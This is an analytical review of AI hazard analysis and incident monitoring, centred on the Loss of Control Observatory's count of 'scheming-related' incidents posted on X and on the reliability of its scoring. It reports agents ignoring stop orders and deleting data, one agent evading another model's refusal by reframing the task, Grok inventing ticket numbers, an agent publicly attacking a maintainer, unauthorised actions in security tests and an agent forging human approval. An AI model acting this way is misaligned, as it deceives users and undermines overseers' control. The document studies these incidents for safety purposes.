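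Other researchers have begun to test Mylius's suggestion that AI could do part of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues had one model draft loss scenarios and a second model group them, and they warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats the AI tool as a system that needs its own STPA. The hazards it identifies include a misleading system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. Current models can probably draft most of an STPA, so the main shortage is likely to be of people who can judge the draft's quality.

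There is much less evidence that AI developers have adopted STPA. Ziosi and colleagues describe five techniques for identifying the sources of AI risk, including failure mode and effects analysis but not STPA. No frontier developer appears to have published the kind of pilot Mylius proposed. Google DeepMind would be well placed to run one, since Google began teaching STPA to its engineers in 2021 and three of its staff were still teaching it to others in *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, 2026).

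## Incident monitoring: learning from AI failures after release

Hazard analysis depends on assumptions about how a system and the people around it will behave. Some of these assumptions will be wrong, and incidents after release help show which. Mylius has worked on two ways of gathering this evidence for AI: sorting incidents already reported, mostly in the news, and searching social media for incidents that never reach the news.

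### The AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors review each one. The reports vary in detail and have no common structure, so it is hard to tell how many incidents involved fraud, for example, or how serious they were. Mylius built the AI Incident Tracker to answer such questions automatically.

The tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) calls a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the reports, writes a summary and lists the harms. It also records whether a person or an AI system caused the incident, whether the cause was deliberate, whether it happened before or after release, and which of 23 kinds of risk the incident illustrates. In the second call, the model receives only the structured list of harms and rates the severity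 of each.

Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. An angry article about a chatbot's insult, for instance, might lead the model to rate a small harm as a large one. But if the model overlooks a harm in the first call, it cannot rate that harm in the second. The tool stores a short reason for every decision, so a person can trace most mistakes to their source.

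In April 2025, Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. In a few cases the gap was much wider, sometimes because the reports were thin or inconsistent. Errors were more common for harms that are hard to quantify. A two-point error can wrongly add an incident to the Tracker's preset view of "severe or catastrophic" harm, which starts at a rating of 4, or leave one out.

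The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now covers 1,600 incidents and has 13 harm categories, up from 10. The categories include physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. Software from Arcola AI classifies each incident, assigns it a risk level under the EU's AI Act and rates its impact on national security.

The current version's accuracy is unclear. On one page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article. The Tracker's main page says that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. One of these statements is probably out of date. Until the article appears, the only published figure for the tool's errors comes from the April 2025 spot-check of an older version. Outside validation would be especially useful because Mylius leads the project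 and co-founded the company that supplies the software.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year between 2021 and 2025, as did the share that people caused deliberately. Over the same period, there was a fall in the share that the tool attributes to AI that was not capable or robust enough. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

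That last trend does not mean that AI fails less often. If failures stayed at 50 a year while scams rose from 50 to 150, failures would fall from half of all incidents to a quarter. News coverage also affects the proportions. Reporters are likely to cover a scam that uses a fake video of a celebrity, but a programmer whose AI agent deleted some files will probably only post about it online.

Comparing the Tracker with the policy documents in Mylius's governance mapping project could reveal common harms that policymakers have neglected, but it would not show whether existing rules work.

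### The Loss of Control Observatory

Through its Loss of Control Observatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looks for evidence like the programmer's complaint. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) presents the method and the first results from a prototype.

Most evidence of scheming comes from experiments, where researchers often contrive the situation and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The results also do not show how often scheming happens in ordinary use. News-based databases cover ordinary use, but an incident can take months to appear in one, which is too slow for a government that might need to respond within hours.

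The team therefore collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the text and images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The team counted a report as credible if it scored at least 5, and merged reports of the same event.

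| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Reports left after screening | 183,420 |
| Credible reports (5 or more out of 9) | 895 |
| Unique incidents | 698 |

The team calls these incidents "scheming-related" rather than "scheming" because an incident can count if it is only covert or only contrary to what users or developers want. For example, an incident counts if an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

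One agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. When Google's Gemini refused to produce a transcript of a YouTube video, another agent, Claude Code, got it by presenting the task as help for people with hearing impairments. Over several months, xAI's Grok told a user that staff were reviewing their suggested edits to Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, and made up ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that didn't exist.

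### The matplotlib case

The evidence for most of the incidents is modest. Of the 698, 516 scored 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

The incident that scored 8 involved matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language with about 130 million downloads a month. An AI agent submitted a code change, which maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

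Shaffer Shane and colleagues are right to find this worrying, because the agent took several steps towards its goal and put pressure on a person who controlled an important piece of software. The case is also better documented than most, since both the target and the agent's owner gave their accounts. But the agent attacked Shambaugh in public, so the strongest case in the collection was not clearly covert. The team classes it as strategic misalignment, meaning several steps towards a goal the user did not intend, and not as scheming in the full sense.

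### How reliable is the scoring?

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts and the team compared their ratings with those of nine language models. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the share of posts that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and E is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus.

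This is a good result, but it does not show that the model is a better judge than a person. The consensus was usually the average of two ratings, which is less erratic than one person's rating and so easier to agree with. The team also used the same 52 posts that produced the 0.77 to choose the best of nine models, which probably makes the figure a little too high.

The measure also gives little weight to the disagreement that matters most for the count, which is between scores of 4 and 5. A post needs a score of at least 5 to count as credible, and about three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Because the measure squares each difference, a disagreement between 4 and 5 gets one-sixteenth the weight of one between 1 and 5.

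False alarms are also a problem because only about one in 200 of the reports that passed screening were rated credible. If the model wrongly scored just 0.25% of the other reports at 5 or more, about 450 of the 895 would be false alarms, or half. A test on 52 posts cannot rule out such a small error rate. The obvious remedy is for people to check a random sample of the 895.

### Why did the number of incidents rise?

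The main finding is that incidents rose almost fivefold in four months, much faster than online complaints about AI.

| | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Reports left after screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts reacting negatively to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The rise is far too large to be day-to-day variation. False alarms are also unlikely to explain it, because at a constant error rate they would have grown only as fast as the screened reports, which grew 1.7 times. Three main explanations remain: AI systems misbehaved more often, people used agents more, or people became more likely to post good evidence of what went wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not try to choose between them.

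Better reporting probably explains some of the increase. The comparison with screened reports accounts for more people posting about the subject, but not for a change in what they post. If more users learned to attach a full screenshot of the agent's actions, more posts would reach a score of 5 even if nothing else changed.

Wider use of agents is probably the largest factor. Agents can act on a user's behalf, so they can do things that a chatbot that only answers questions cannot, such as delete a database. Many of the recorded incidents involve agents, including coding agents. Developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). The timing also fits, since several new agentic models came out in February and incidents averaged ten a day in the last month of the study, up from fewer than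 four a day in the middle three months.

New models might also be more inclined to misbehave, but the data cannot show this without a count of how often agents were used. If incidents rose fivefold, the risk per use would be unchanged if use also rose fivefold, and would have halved if use rose tenfold. AI companies could supply these counts for their own models, but no one has a full count for open models that people run on their own computers.

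Some press coverage overlooked this. The American news site Common Dreams reported that chatbots were scheming against users nearly five times as often as in October, but the study shows only that the team found nearly five times as many incidents in posts on X. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told the site that the behaviour was dangerous, but placed much of the responsibility on companies that sell AI for unsuitable tasks. His point about blame is reasonable and fits the view that wider use is causing the increase, but it does not test the study's method.

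### What happened after March

The observatory's later figures make a steady upward trend less likely. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Centre's August update, the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, slightly more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August.

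June's figure is about five incidents a day, half the March peak. If incidents had kept growing at their winter rate, there would have been about 70 a day by late July. AI models improved throughout this period, so a rising tendency to scheme would not by itself explain why the count fell by half and then recovered. Bursts of public attention, changes in how people used agents, or changes in the observatory's methods could all have contributed.

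### Fakes, missing users and honest mistakes

Some of the incidents may not be genuine, because people can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that provoked the behaviour. The team told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and unclear cases, and considers links to shared conversations more reliable because users cannot alter them. It compares the method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every report in that scheme either, but investigators can use clusters of similar reports to decide where to look.

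The posts also come from one platform, X, whose users include many programmers and AI enthusiasts. A hospital or bank whose agent went wrong would probably not post the transcript there, and many ordinary users would not recognise the problem. The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher than the observatory's count, even if some recorded incidents are false.

The hardest part is telling intent from error. An agent that deletes the wrong files may be pursuing a goal of its own, or it may have misunderstood the request. The team told the scoring model to assume an error when the intent was unclear. Even so, Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence might explain the more severe harms better than scheming does. In one case, Claude Code deleted a system that held two and a half years of student work. In another, an internal coding agent at Amazon's cloud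 business decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.

The team also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The same caution should apply to confessions, because language models often agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. In several of the recorded cases, the system "admitted" to deception after the user accused it, but what the agent did is better evidence than its explanation.

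The distinction affects the remedy, though it matters little to someone who has lost their files. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions should prevent many errors, but an agent that hides what it is doing also requires monitoring that it cannot evade.

### What the news misses

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. This seriously limits the Tracker, which takes all its data from that database. However well its software classifies the reports, it cannot correct for incidents that nobody submitted. The apparent decline in capability failures is especially doubtful because many of the observatory's cases could belong in that category.

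The two collections also differ greatly in size. *AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new entries in the database for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). The observatory recorded about twice that many in July 2026 alone. It uses a looser standard, under which a post can count even if nobody was harmed, so the difference reflects coverage more than risk.

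The AI Incident Database does record some cases of agents acting on their own, especially when an institution makes them public. One entry concerns tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Many were reportedly attempts to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code.

Developers' own records may be a better source than the news or social media. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security test in the summer of 2026, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. This supports their call for independent incident reporting and suggests that companies sometimes search their own records only when they have a reason to.

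A single well-documented incident can be more useful to a safety engineer than the monthly total. IT之家 reports that the observatory's August update includes an agent that was supposed to wait for human approval but forged the authorisation and went ahead. Many developers rely on approval steps to keep agents under control. A safety case that depends on such a step now needs separate evidence that the agent cannot forge the approval.
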